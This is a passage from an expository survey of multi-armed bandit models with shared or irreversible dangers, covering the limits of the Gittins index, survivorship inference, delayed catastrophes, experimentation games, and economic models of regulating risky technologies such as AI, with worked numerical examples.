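Ordinary rewards can also depend on one unknown number. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis) gives arm i the mean reward ηᵢ + uᵢZ, where the player knows ηᵢ and uᵢ but not Z. If no uᵢ is zero, every pull gives information about Z, so any policy eventually learns it. A greedy player, who always pulls the arm that looks best on current estimates, therefore settles on the best arm. Averaged over a smooth prior for Z, the greedy player's regret over T rounds grows only as ln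 T, regardless of the number of arms.

This changes when one arm has uᵢ = 0, as a safe arm with a known reward does. Mersereau and colleagues prove that, with normal noise and discounted rewards, even the optimal policy may then settle permanently on the safe arm when a risky arm is better. After a run of bad luck, the player underestimates Z and switches to the safe arm, whose rewards cannot correct the estimate. In the simple shared-hazard model, the good state produces no false alarms, so a player who has started pulling risky arms never retreats by mistake. The player can instead err by refusing the first risky pull when the state is good, and will never discover the error.

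### Why the Gittins index fails

The Gittins theorem requires the arms to be independent, and a shared hazard makes them dependent. An arm that is unattractive in itself may then be worth pulling because it can test the others with little loss.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the safe arm pays 0, and the chance of the bad state is 10%. There are two risky arms:

- A factory pays 1 per round in the good state and loses 100 per round in the bad state.
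- A small pilot plant using the same process loses 0.1 per round in the good state and 0.5 per round in the bad state.

One round at either plant reveals the state. If the player tries the factory and keeps it only in the good state, the expected discounted reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The expected discounted time is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so the factory's index is about −0.11. The pilot plant's reward is never more than −0.1, so its index can't exceed −0.1. The safe arm has the highest index, 0, so a player who follows the index rule chooses it in every round and gets a total reward of 0.

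A better plan is to run the pilot plant once, at an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the state is good, the player opens the factory in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 after discounting. If it is bad, the player takes the safe arm. Since the good state has probability 0.9, the plan is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.14, or about 8. The index leaves out this value because it is calculated by comparing the pilot plant with a fixed income, while the plant's only benefit is information about the factory.

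Such a test has to reveal the danger with less risk than pulling the arm the player wants to use. The simplest shared-hazard model has no such test, because every risky pull is equally dangerous and equally informative. The player may as well pull the risky arm with the highest reward.

Scully and Terenin discuss a practical compromise for Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to an unknown function whose values at different inputs are correlated. The exact optimal policy is intractable, so they recalculate every input's index from the updated beliefs after each observation. An observation of one input can then change the indices of others. This would not help in the factory example, because the player would still choose the safe arm in the first round and would never make an observation that changed the indices.

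The exact approach is to plan for all the arms together. This is easy with two states of the world, because the probability the player assigns to the bad state summarizes everything the player has learned. For arms that depend on one another within clusters, *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Dependent Arms* (Pandey, Chakrabarti and Agarwal) derives an optimal policy for discounted rewards and an approximation with a proven error bound.

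### What a survivor can infer

If a disaster kills the player, anyone still playing has never seen one, whether the state is good or bad. This might suggest that a clean record is no evidence about the state.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) examines this argument as applied to natural catastrophes. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out the possibility that a typical region of space is sterilized as often as every thousand years, because observers would find that their own planet had survived however frequent such events were. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no one could observe.

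Thomas replies that what matters is the evidence people actually have, even if they could not easily have had any other. Surviving n pulls is evidence for the good state, because survival is more likely in that state. Once players know they have survived, they learn nothing more from the absence of a fatal disaster.

If 1,000 players each face the shared hazard above, 900 in good worlds and 100 in bad ones, all 900 in good worlds will be alive after 50 pulls, along with about eight of the others. Every survivor has the same record of 50 safe pulls, and about eight in 908 of them, or 0.8%, are in a bad world, which matches the figure from Bayes' rule.

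A clean record can be worthless as evidence if it was chosen for being clean. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. The researcher would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. Had the researcher chosen ten young people at random and seen them all reach 100, the result would be good evidence for the diet. Similarly, a bandit player who fixes a prior before the first pull can treat a clean record as evidence of safety, but someone who interviews only the survivors of dangerous experiments cannot.

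The same reasoning applies to near misses. Suppose each generation faces a volcanic eruption with unknown probability P, and each eruption has a 10% chance of ending all life. Survivors who record k eruptions in n generations should estimate P just as they would estimate the bias of a coin from k heads in n tosses. Eruptions are underrepresented in histories that have survivors (they occur in about 47% of generations if P is 0.5), but long survival is also evidence that P is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. The probability of the survivors' history is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.9ᵏ, and the last factor does not depend on P.

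Unlike a bandit player, survivors of ancient catastrophes would never have existed if history had gone badly. Thomas argues that they should still reach the same estimate as an imaginary Martian who studies the same record but would have existed in any case. A player who was present before the first pull can apply Bayes' rule without settling whether Thomas is right.

Under Bayes' rule, a short run of pulls without a catastrophe is almost no evidence against a rare danger, so survivors may feel safer than they should. If each pull in the bad state causes a catastrophe with probability λ, it takes about 1/λ uneventful pulls to cut the odds of that state by a factor of 2.7. With λ = 0.001, 50 such pulls lower the belief in the bad state only from 10% to 9.6%.

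Uncertainty about λ also slows learning in the long run. If every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely in the bad state, the average chance of surviving n pulls there is 1/(n + 1). After 500 pulls without a catastrophe, the belief in the bad state is still 0.02%, while with λ known to be 0.05 it would be below one in a trillion. Most of the remaining belief is on small values of λ, which are the hardest to rule out.

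Survival also does not show that starting was wise. The players in the example accepted a 9.2% chance of disaster, and the survivors' low belief in the danger afterwards does not reduce that chance. Their next pull still has about a 0.04% chance of disaster, which may be too high if the loss is large enough.

### Partly shared danger

Real dangers are often only partly shared between arms. Two drugs from the same family may both be toxic, but one can be toxic without the other. A hierarchical prior represents this with an uncertain common factor and separate uncertainty about each arm that remains once the common factor is known.

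Suppose the world is suspect with probability 0.2. In a suspect world, each of five arms is dangerous with probability 0.5, independently of the others; otherwise all five are harmless. Each arm then has a 10% chance of being dangerous, as before. A dangerous arm causes a disaster on 5% of pulls. If the player pulls four of the arms ten times each without a disaster, the chance that the untried fifth arm is dangerous falls to 4.6%. It would fall to 1.4% if the hazard were fully shared, and would stay at 10% if the dangers were independent.

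Even if the player proved the other four arms harmless, the fifth would still have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, because a suspect world can contain four harmless arms and a dangerous fifth. To reduce that chance further, the player has to test the fifth arm itself.

Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits*, analyse learning with such a prior for ordinary rewards. In their setting the common factor links m separate tasks, each a bandit problem of its own, such as choosing recommendations for m users. Their rule, HierTS, extends Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a random guess about the unknown means from current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. In each task the player takes three steps:

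1. Draw a value for the common factor from current beliefs, which use data from all the tasks.
2. Draw values for this task's means, given the common factor and the task's own data.
3. Pull the arm with the highest drawn mean, then update beliefs.

More data from one task gives limited information about the common factor. With normal distributions, N pulls of an arm in one task count as a single observation of that arm's common mean, with variance σ₀² + σ²/N, where σ₀² measures how much tasks differ and σ² is the noise variance of one reward. If σ₀ is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, increasing N from 10 to 200 lowers the variance only from 0.035 to 0.011. No amount of data from that task takes it below 0.01, so learning more about the common factor requires new tasks.

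For m tasks with up to n pulls each, Hong and colleagues bound the average regret over the prior. Apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem, the bound is of order

m√n + √(mn).

The larger term is the regret from learning the m tasks, which the player would incur even if the common factor were known. The smaller term is the regret from learning the common factor, and its share of the total shrinks as m grows. The factor in front of m√n depends on how much the tasks differ, so using the link between them reduces regret most when they are very similar. In simulations with ten tasks, HierTS had lower regret than Thompson sampling that treated the tasks as unrelated. It nearly matched a version that was given the common factor when the prior for that factor was narrow, and did less well when the prior was wide.

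These bounds don't protect against disasters. They average over the prior and assume normally distributed means and noise, under which an extreme loss is very unlikely. Thompson sampling is also badly suited to a shared hazard. If the bad state has probability 0.1, the player draws the good state 90% of the time and pulls a risky arm, however large the possible loss. The size of the loss affects the choice only when the player draws the bad state.

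### Unknown thresholds and delayed harm

In the models so far, the player learns of a disaster immediately. But harm can begin unnoticed and appear much later, as when warming commits an ice sheet to melting decades before anyone can tell. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies a planner who controls a level, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of infected people. Passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which occurs only after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe when it occurs but can't see when it is triggered.

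The possible levels resemble correlated arms, because if one level is below the threshold, so are all the lower ones. Without a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe, a planner who has reached a level safely knows that it and all lower levels are safe. With a delay, the planner may have already crossed the threshold without knowing it.

Liski and Salanié define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. If M is the highest level so far and F(M) is the prior probability that the threshold lies below M,

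legacy = 1 − (1 − F(M)) / (prior probability of no catastrophe by now).

Suppose the planner moves once to a level with a 10% chance of being past the threshold and stays there. The delay has an exponential distribution with an average of 20 years, so the chance that a triggered catastrophe is still pending after t years is e^(−t/20). The legacy after t quiet years is

0.1e^(−t/20) / (0.1e^(−t/20) + 0.9).

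This is the shared-hazard formula with e^(−t/20) in place of (1 − λ)ⁿ. The legacy is 9.6% after one year and 0.9% after fifty. Two planners at the same level can therefore have very different beliefs, depending on when each reached it.

Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, emphasize that the planner now learns by waiting. Unlike in a standard bandit problem, beliefs improve even after the planner stops experimenting, which can make it worthwhile to start again.

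Whether it does depends on how far retreat would limit the damage. When a skater falls through the ice, what matters is the distance to the shore at that moment, not the furthest point reached earlier. Let D(Q) be the damage from a catastrophe that occurs at level Q, and let h(Q) be the rate at which a further small rise would trigger one if none has been triggered so far. Let c be a factor below 1 that discounts the damage for the delay. The analysis uses two reference levels:

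- Q_E is where a planner who knew that nothing had been triggered would stop. There, the benefit of a small further rise equals c × h(Q) × D(Q), the expected damage from triggering a catastrophe.
- Q_D is where a planner who knew that a catastrophe was coming would want to be. There, the same benefit equals c × D′(Q), the extra damage from being at a slightly higher level when it arrives.

If damage depends little on the level, Q_E is below Q_D. A planner who starts well below both raises the level steadily, then stops for good at a level between them. The stopping rule weights the harm from triggering a catastrophe by 1 − legacy and the harm from making one worse by legacy. The higher the legacy when the planner stops, the higher the final level. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the catastrophe is probably on its way and lowering the level would barely reduce the damage, the planner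 may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

If damage rises steeply with the level, Q_D is below Q_E, and a high legacy makes the planner more cautious. The planner may first lower the level so that a pending catastrophe would do less harm. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner raises the level again. If the earlier maximum was below Q_E, the level eventually passes it and approaches Q_E, so experimentation stops and later resumes. If the earlier maximum was at or above Q_E, the level returns to that maximum and goes no further. These long-run results assume that the optimal path stays below both the level the planner would choose if catastrophes were impossible and the highest possible threshold.

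A pandemic model in the 2026 paper shows both patterns. The level is the number of infected people, and the catastrophe is a collapse of the health system. In a simulation that gives great weight to the economy, Q_E is 50 and Q_D is 110 in the model's units, and infections rise from 32 to a final level between the two. In another that gives more weight to lives, infections start at 230. With any positive legacy, the optimal policy is a complete lockdown, followed by a gradual return to 230 if no collapse occurs. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but does not change the final level.

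Fatalism can be optimal even when it makes a catastrophe certain. In a version of the model where the level is total carbon emissions, benefits are proportional to emissions and damage rises linearly with the total. If the benefit per unit is high enough compared with the extra damage, there is a critical legacy above which the best policy is to emit at the maximum rate for ever. This result depends heavily on assuming that damage is finite and rises slowly. Adding a large fixed loss to every catastrophe lowers Q_E but leaves Q_D unchanged, because a planner who is sure the catastrophe is coming can no longer avoid the fixed part. A mistaken belief that it is already too late to avoid a catastrophe could therefore do great harm.

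*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a planner who can slow the level's rise but can't reverse it. Passing the unknown threshold raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a fixed positive value, and a catastrophe ends all further benefits. Survival is again good news, but here it makes the planner more careful, because it means that the threshold is probably still ahead and there is more to lose by crossing it. In the simple shared-hazard model, survival instead means that further pulls are probably harmless. Once the planner is almost sure that the level has passed the threshold, restraint no longer helps, and actions rise towards what someone who ignored the future would choose.

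Delayed results can cause pauses even when the hidden outcome would be welcome. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models investors competing in a research race whose results arrive late. Their investment declines, stops and then starts again. If results arrived immediately, investment would stay constant until the investors became too pessimistic, and then end for good.

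## Many decision-makers facing the same unknown danger

Aircraft makers have tried to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After fires on Boeing's 787 raised suspicions about its lithium-ion batteries, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for the A350. When several players share such a hazard, every pull of a risky arm gives all of them evidence, but the player who pulls it may suffer all the harm, so each would like the others to go first.

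### Breakdowns that cost only one player

Keller and Rady (2015) use the battery example in *Breakdowns* to introduce a game in which N players each divide their effort between a safe arm and a risky arm. The safe arm costs c per unit of time. The risky arm costs nothing unless it breaks down, which happens only in the bad state, at rate λ. Each breakdown costs the player who suffers it h on average. The state is the same for everyone, and all players see one another's choices and breakdowns. The first breakdown reveals the bad state, and because λh is greater than c, everyone then returns to the safe arm for good.

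A player who thought only about current costs would use the risky arm if the belief in the bad state, p, were below c/(λh). Players who cooperate to minimize their average cost should accept more risk, because they also gain information. They should all use the risky arm until the first breakdown if p is below

(r + Nλ)c / (λ(rh + Nc)),

where r is the discount rate. In the bad state the first breakdown arrives at rate Nλ. One player then pays h, and all N players pay c from then on. The formula gives the belief at which this plan costs the same as never leaving the safe arm.

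Keller and Rady plot the case r = 1, λ = 1, c = 2 and h = 8. The threshold is 0.25 for a player who considers only current costs, 0.40 for a single player who plans ahead, and 0.50 for two who cooperate. It would be 0.79 for ten cooperating players, and it approaches 1 as the group grows, since any number of players can learn from one player's breakdown. This increase depends on each breakdown harming only one player. If every breakdown cost every player h, the same calculation would give 0.30 for two players and about 0.20 for a very large group, so a larger group should be more cautious.

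Players who don't cooperate experiment less. Keller and Rady prove that there is only one equilibrium in which all players behave alike and respond only to the current belief. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. With two players and the same numbers, both use the risky arm fully if p is below 0.33. Between 0.33 and about 0.46 they divide their effort between the arms, and above that neither uses the risky arm. At p = 0.40, each puts only about 29% of their effort into the risky arm because they free-ride, holding back in the hope of learning from the other. Both would be better off if both used it fully.

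The presence of others also encourages experimentation. A lone player would give up on the risky arm at any belief above 0.40, but two players still experiment a little at 0.45. If one player experiments and no breakdown occurs, the other becomes more willing to experiment, which benefits the first.

In other equilibria, the players take turns experimenting. In the most unequal of these with two players, the player who sits out the earliest and most doubtful trials ends up worse off than the one who makes them, because the player who waited has to take over the experimenting later. Free-riding therefore harms the group and does not necessarily benefit the free-rider.

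If good arms also break down occasionally, a breakdown no longer proves that an arm is bad. Suppose a good arm breaks down at rate 0.1 and a bad one at rate 1. A player who assigns probability 0.10 to the bad state would raise it to 0.53 after one breakdown, and might or might not keep using the arm. Keller and Rady show that players still use the arm fully when this probability is low, divide their effort in a middle range, and stop using the arm above that range, but the thresholds no longer have simple formulas.

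### When players cannot see who is experimenting

Decision-makers often learn of each other's accidents but not of each other's decisions to take the risk. For example, people hear about tax evaders who get caught, but not about everyone who evades tax. A period without accidents is therefore hard to interpret, because it may mean that the risky arm is safe or that nobody has been using it.

*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) keeps the costs of the conclusive breakdown game but hides the players' actions from one another. In the only symmetric equilibrium, neither player ever starts using the risky arm if the initial belief is above the single-player threshold, which is 0.40 in the example. If the belief is below 0.33, both players start immediately. In between, each player chooses a starting time at random and then uses the risky arm fully until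 someone has a breakdown.

Suppose the initial belief is 0.38, and measure time in units of the average wait for a breakdown on a bad arm. Bonatti and Hörner's formula then gives each of the two players a 9% chance of starting immediately and a 54% chance of waiting until time 1.13. Otherwise, the player starts at a random time in between.

The players randomize because no fixed pair of starting times is stable. A player whose rival is about to start would rather wait and learn from the results, but if the rival will start late, the player would rather start now because waiting wastes time. Steady partial use of the risky arm is also unstable, because a player who uses it slightly more and sees no breakdown becomes more optimistic and then wants to use it fully.

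Players who start at different times can disagree even though they have the same public record. A player who started early has good reason to attribute the lack of breakdowns to a safe arm, while one who is still waiting has to consider that the other may be waiting too.

Hiding actions raises everyone's costs in the symmetric equilibrium. At a belief of 0.43, two players who could see each other's actions would begin cautiously and speed up if nothing went wrong, while two who couldn't would stay with the safe arm for ever. When actions are hidden, adding players makes each one wait longer and lowers nobody's expected cost. These results give a reason to publish how widely people use a risky product as well as how often it fails. Bonatti and Hörner mention a US Food and Drug Administration system that provides both kinds of information about medical devices.

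### When the risky arms are opposites

*Negatively Correlated Bandits* (Klein and Rady, 2010) studies two players who each have a risky arm, when exactly one of the arms is good. For example, two drug companies may be looking for a cure, one on the theory that a virus causes the disease and the other on the theory that a bacterium does. A good arm produces occasional breakthroughs and a bad one produces nothing. If only one player tries and fails for a while, the other becomes more confident in their own arm. If both try and neither succeeds, their beliefs don't change.

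Suppose the safe arm yields 1 per unit of time, and both the discount rate and the rate of breakthroughs on a good arm are 1. If a good arm yields 1.2 per unit of time on average, each player uses their own risky arm only when at least 71% sure that it is the good one. If the players start out thinking either risky arm is equally likely to be good, neither tries theirs, so they never learn which one is. A planner maximizing their joint reward would also leave both risky arms untried, because the possible gain is so small.

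If a good arm yields 3, each player experiments when the chance that their own arm is good is above 33%. The planner's threshold is 29%, so there is still some free-riding. But one of the two arms must be good, so at least one player always has a chance of 50% or more and keeps experimenting, and the players eventually discover which arm is good. The same is true whenever a good arm yields more than 1.5. With a common state, by contrast, failures discourage everyone at once, and learning through breakthroughs stops too early.

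These results are about breakthroughs and don't carry over directly to dangers. Klein and Rady note that the planner's solution for low payoffs would change if a pull could also bring sudden bad news. An accident on one arm would raise the value of the other, and the planner would want more experimentation than a lone player would choose. Their long-run result also weakens if both arms might be bad, because learning can then stop before anyone knows the truth. In the equilibria they construct, though, this happens no more often than a planner would want.

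### A catastrophe that harms everyone

In the breakdown games, players learn from one another's losses without sharing them. In Pitsuwan's game of successive generations, whose planner appeared earlier, players also share the harm. Each generation lives for two periods, and only the young choose. The safe arm is worth 0. The risky technology gives the young a certain benefit s, but in the bad state each use has probability λ of causing a catastrophe, in which everyone alive, young and old, loses 1 for that period only. Because λ is greater than s, nobody uses the technology again after a catastrophe.

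Let p be the current generation's belief in the bad state, and let a be 1 if it uses the technology and 0 if it doesn't. Let p′ and a′ be the next generation's belief and choice. With discount factor δ, the current generation's payoff is

(s − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′.

The term (s − pλ)a is the benefit to a generation of its own choice minus the expected harm to itself. The rest is the harm it can expect in old age from the next generation's choice, which matters only if no catastrophe has already happened.

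Pitsuwan describes two externalities with opposite effects. The young ignore the harm to the old, which leads to too much experimentation (the payoff externality). They also ignore the value of their experience to future generations, which leads to too little (the informational externality).

The informational link also affects a generation's own old age. With s = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a generation that considered only the current period would use the technology if p were below s/λ = 0.2. If it expects the next generation to use the technology only after it has done so itself without a catastrophe, its expected loss from use is 0.5p now plus 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5p in old age, a total of 0.725p. It should therefore use the technology only if p is below 0.1/0.725, or about 0.14.

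Suppose instead that the current generation expects the next one to use the technology anyway. A catastrophe now would stop the next generation from risking another, which avoids a loss of 0.225p. The net loss is then 0.275p, and the threshold rises to 0.36. The current generation takes the benefit because it expects to face the danger in any case.

Pitsuwan proves that every threshold in a certain range is an equilibrium if all generations follow it. The range runs from the larger of s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))) and (s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 − s) up to s/(λ(1 − δλ)). If the game has a known last period, the range shrinks to the short-sighted threshold s/λ.

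A planner who counts the welfare of all generations uses the technology if p is below

(s/λ)(δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2(1 − δ)).

The factor of 2 appears because a catastrophe harms two generations at once. In the example, the planner's threshold is 0.2 × 0.55/0.29, or 0.38. Every equilibrium therefore has too little experimentation, though the one with the most comes close to the planner's choice. With δ = 0.5, the planner's threshold drops to 0.14, while the equilibrium thresholds range from 0.16 to 0.27, so every equilibrium has too much experimentation. For δ between about 0.57 and 0.89, one equilibrium matches the planner's choice exactly.

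Pitsuwan finds that letting the old vote can correct excessive experimentation if they have less say than the young. With δ = 0.5, giving the young about 71% of the political weight makes the planner's threshold an equilibrium. Giving young and old an equal say always leads to too little experimentation, because the old share the danger but get neither the benefit nor the use of the information. When the generations already experiment too little without the old voting, giving the old any share of power cannot help.

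### Temporary and permanent damage

The planner's threshold rises towards 1 as δ approaches 1, so a very patient planner would try the technology even if it were almost certainly dangerous. This follows from the assumption that a catastrophe does harm for only one period. The planner stops after the first catastrophe, so the expected loss in the bad state never exceeds 2. In the good state, the technology yields s in every period, and the total grows without limit as the planner becomes more patient, so for a sufficiently patient planner even a small chance of the good state outweighs the possible loss.

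Pitsuwan also solves the game for a catastrophe whose damage never ends. The planner's threshold becomes

(s/λ)(δλ + 1 − δ) / (δs + 2),

and greater patience now lowers it. As δ approaches 1, it tends to s/(s + 2).

A simple calculation confirms this limit. Suppose that a catastrophe costs a total of D in every later period. In the bad state, a planner who keeps using the technology will almost surely cause a catastrophe, and to a very patient planner the wait before it happens is negligible. The choice is then between gaining s per period for ever with probability 1 − p and losing D per period for ever with probability p. Using the technology is worthwhile only if (1 − p)s > pD, which means

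p < s/(s + D).

In Pitsuwan's model, two generations lose 1 each in every period, so D = 2. With s = 0.1, the limit is 0.048. If D were 100, it would be 0.001. The fragility λ does not affect the limit, because a patient planner cares about whether a permanent catastrophe will happen and hardly at all about when.

The thresholds for s = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 are as follows.

| δ | Planner, temporary damage | Equilibria, temporary damage | Planner, permanent damage | Equilibria, permanent damage |
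|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16–0.27 | 0.07 | 0.11–0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.15–0.31 | 0.06 | 0.10–0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.14–0.36 | 0.05 | 0.09–0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.13–0.40 | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

With permanent damage, all the equilibria in the table are too risky. Generations become more cautious because a catastrophe now harms them in both periods of their lives, and they no longer have a reason to act first. But each still ignores the harm to everyone born later. At δ = 0.9, a generation that causes a permanent catastrophe loses 1.9, while the discounted loss to all generations together is 20.

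Damage that lasts a long time but eventually ends is an intermediate case. If it lasts ten periods, Pitsuwan's formula gives a planner's threshold of 0.08 at δ = 0.9, close to the permanent case. At δ = 0.999 the threshold is 0.84, because ten periods are a small part of the future that the planner cares about. The argument that patience favours experimenting therefore holds only if the damage is short compared with the planner's horizon, and eventual recovery is not enough.

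### How quickly to adopt one technology

A society can also choose how widely to use a risky technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Their main example is generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in every sector, which they call a disaster. Sectors that have not switched escape the damage. Each sector that has switched can return to the old technology with some probability, but otherwise it suffers the damage for ever.

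If a disaster is coming at all, it arrives at rate λ. Let μ be the current belief that it is coming, and η the chance that a sector would be locked in. When the damage is large enough that any sector able to go back should do so, a planner should switch a sector if

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss from being locked in).

As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. The inequality holds first in the sectors where damage would be smallest and later in the others. Gradual adoption is optimal because it keeps the most vulnerable sectors out of danger while society learns. In the 2024 journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman say that adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

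The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be locked in, and the annual damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

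If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years and the last after about 43. At 3.8% a year, the first should switch after about 9 years but the last after about 59. Faster improvement makes the technology attractive sooner, but the damage from misuse also grows with its power. Delay also matters less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

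Private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is very harmful to society can be profitable for the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by barring the technology from the most vulnerable sectors until the danger looks smaller.

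### Whether faster adoption would teach more

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology, so even an economy that has not adopted it learns by waiting whether it is dangerous. In the basic shared-hazard model, by contrast, pulling the safe arm gives no information about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption mainly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

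Gans (2024) makes the opposing case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In a two-period model, full adoption gives a benefit b per period but, with probability μ, also causes damage d, which is larger than b. A planner who adopts a fraction x of the technology in the first period gets that fraction of the benefit and risks the same fraction of the damage. If the technology is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability x, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

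Suppose that the planner can withdraw the technology and that withdrawal ends the damage. Adopting it fully in the first period settles the question. The expected value is b − μd now, plus δ(1 − μ)b from continuing in the second period if the technology proves harmless. This is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, which is inconsistent with its payoffs.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt the technology if μ is below 39%. If the planner could not learn, the limit would be 25%.

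When the planner cannot withdraw the technology, partial adoption may be best. With the same numbers and μ = 20%, the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, so a planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully at once. A planner who can learn does better to adopt about 69% and wait for the result before going further. With μ = 27%, a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt at all, but one who can learn would adopt about 45%.

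Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which the planner learns at a fixed rate without adopting anything, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A planner is optimistic here if they expect a net benefit from immediate adoption and pessimistic if they expect a net loss.

| How the planner learns | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect on early adoption if it is irreversible |
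|---|---|---|
| From use | More | Less for an optimistic planner, possibly more for a pessimistic one |
| In the lab | None | Less for an optimistic planner, none for a pessimistic one |

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the danger. Laboratory tests can show whether a drug is toxic, but Gans argues that they may miss harms that appear only when many people change their behaviour, as with a new social media algorithm. Decision-makers may learn little about such harms from delay alone.

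The case for faster adoption is much weaker when the danger is a catastrophe. In the reversible version of Gans's model, withdrawing the technology also ends the damage. If the damage continued into the second period after withdrawal, full adoption would be better than none only if μ were below about 22%, compared with 39% before. Raising d also lowers the limit, to about 0.2% if d is 1,000 and withdrawal ends the damage. Learning about the harm through use requires suffering some of it, which makes sense only when society can bear the harm.

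The same objection applies to relying on penalties after the event. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) presents a model of two competing lines of research in which making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. But a developer can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives too little protection against the largest losses.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which the regulator decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or first test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release it to the public or withdraw it. They find that this procedure achieves the best outcome for society, while taxes on expected harm do not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe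 their beliefs. Like the pilot plant in the earlier factory example, a sandbox helps only if the trial is much less dangerous than full use.

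## When losses can end the game

A regulator who withdraws an algorithm after a bad trial can still decide what to do next. After some losses, no further choice is possible, and other losses are too large for any later gain to offset. Researchers have modelled these losses in four main ways, and what a player can guarantee depends on the model.

### Four models of irreversible loss

The most direct approach is to let rewards be arbitrarily negative. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, cap the reward for acting at 1 but set no lower limit, so one careless trial can have infinite expected regret. This puts catastrophes on the same scale as ordinary gains, but play continues afterwards with the same options. After losing a million, a player who earns 1 per round breaks even in a million rounds. Because losses have no limit, no number of rounds chosen in advance is sure to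 be enough to recover.

A budget that can run out represents ruin through many small losses. The player starts with B units, adds each reward, which can be negative, and has to stop when nothing is left. If no pull can lose more than 1 unit, no single pull can ruin a player who has 50. This model therefore suits investing better than it suits an experiment in which one test can destroy the laboratory. It also lets gains cancel earlier harm, which is questionable in a drug trial because curing one patient does nothing for another whom the drug has injured.

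In a Markov decision process, an action can change the state of the world, and with it the rewards and choices that follow. The loss of options can be represented by a trap, a state with poor rewards that the player can enter but never leave. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the worst trap reduces the player's reward by at most 1 per remaining round. Two disasters that both reduce reward to zero therefore count as equally bad, even if one destroys much more than the other.

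The fourth model comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximize the product of these chances. No payoff exceeds 1, so a safe round can't make up for a risky one. The model leaves out ordinary reward, so a player who stays perfectly safe and achieves nothing gets the highest possible score.

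### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a player has two untried arms. One pays M in every round, the other loses M, and the player doesn't know which is which. If the player pulls arm A first with probability q, the expected regret from that round is 2Mq when A is the bad arm and 2M(1 − q) when A is the good one. At least one of these is M or more. After one pull the player knows which arm is good, but M can be arbitrarily large, so no rule can guarantee a limit on expected regret that depends only on the number of rounds.

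Liaw and Plaut describe this version, which has unbounded rewards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with traps, in which one action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. If those rewards are 1 and 0 per round, expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2 for at least one of the two ways of matching rewards to actions.

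A safe arm with a reward of 0 does not solve the problem. Suppose an untried arm might give a reward of 1 in every round or might cause a loss of any size. A player who never tries it may miss out on a total reward of T over T rounds, and one who tries it may lose more than any limit set in advance.

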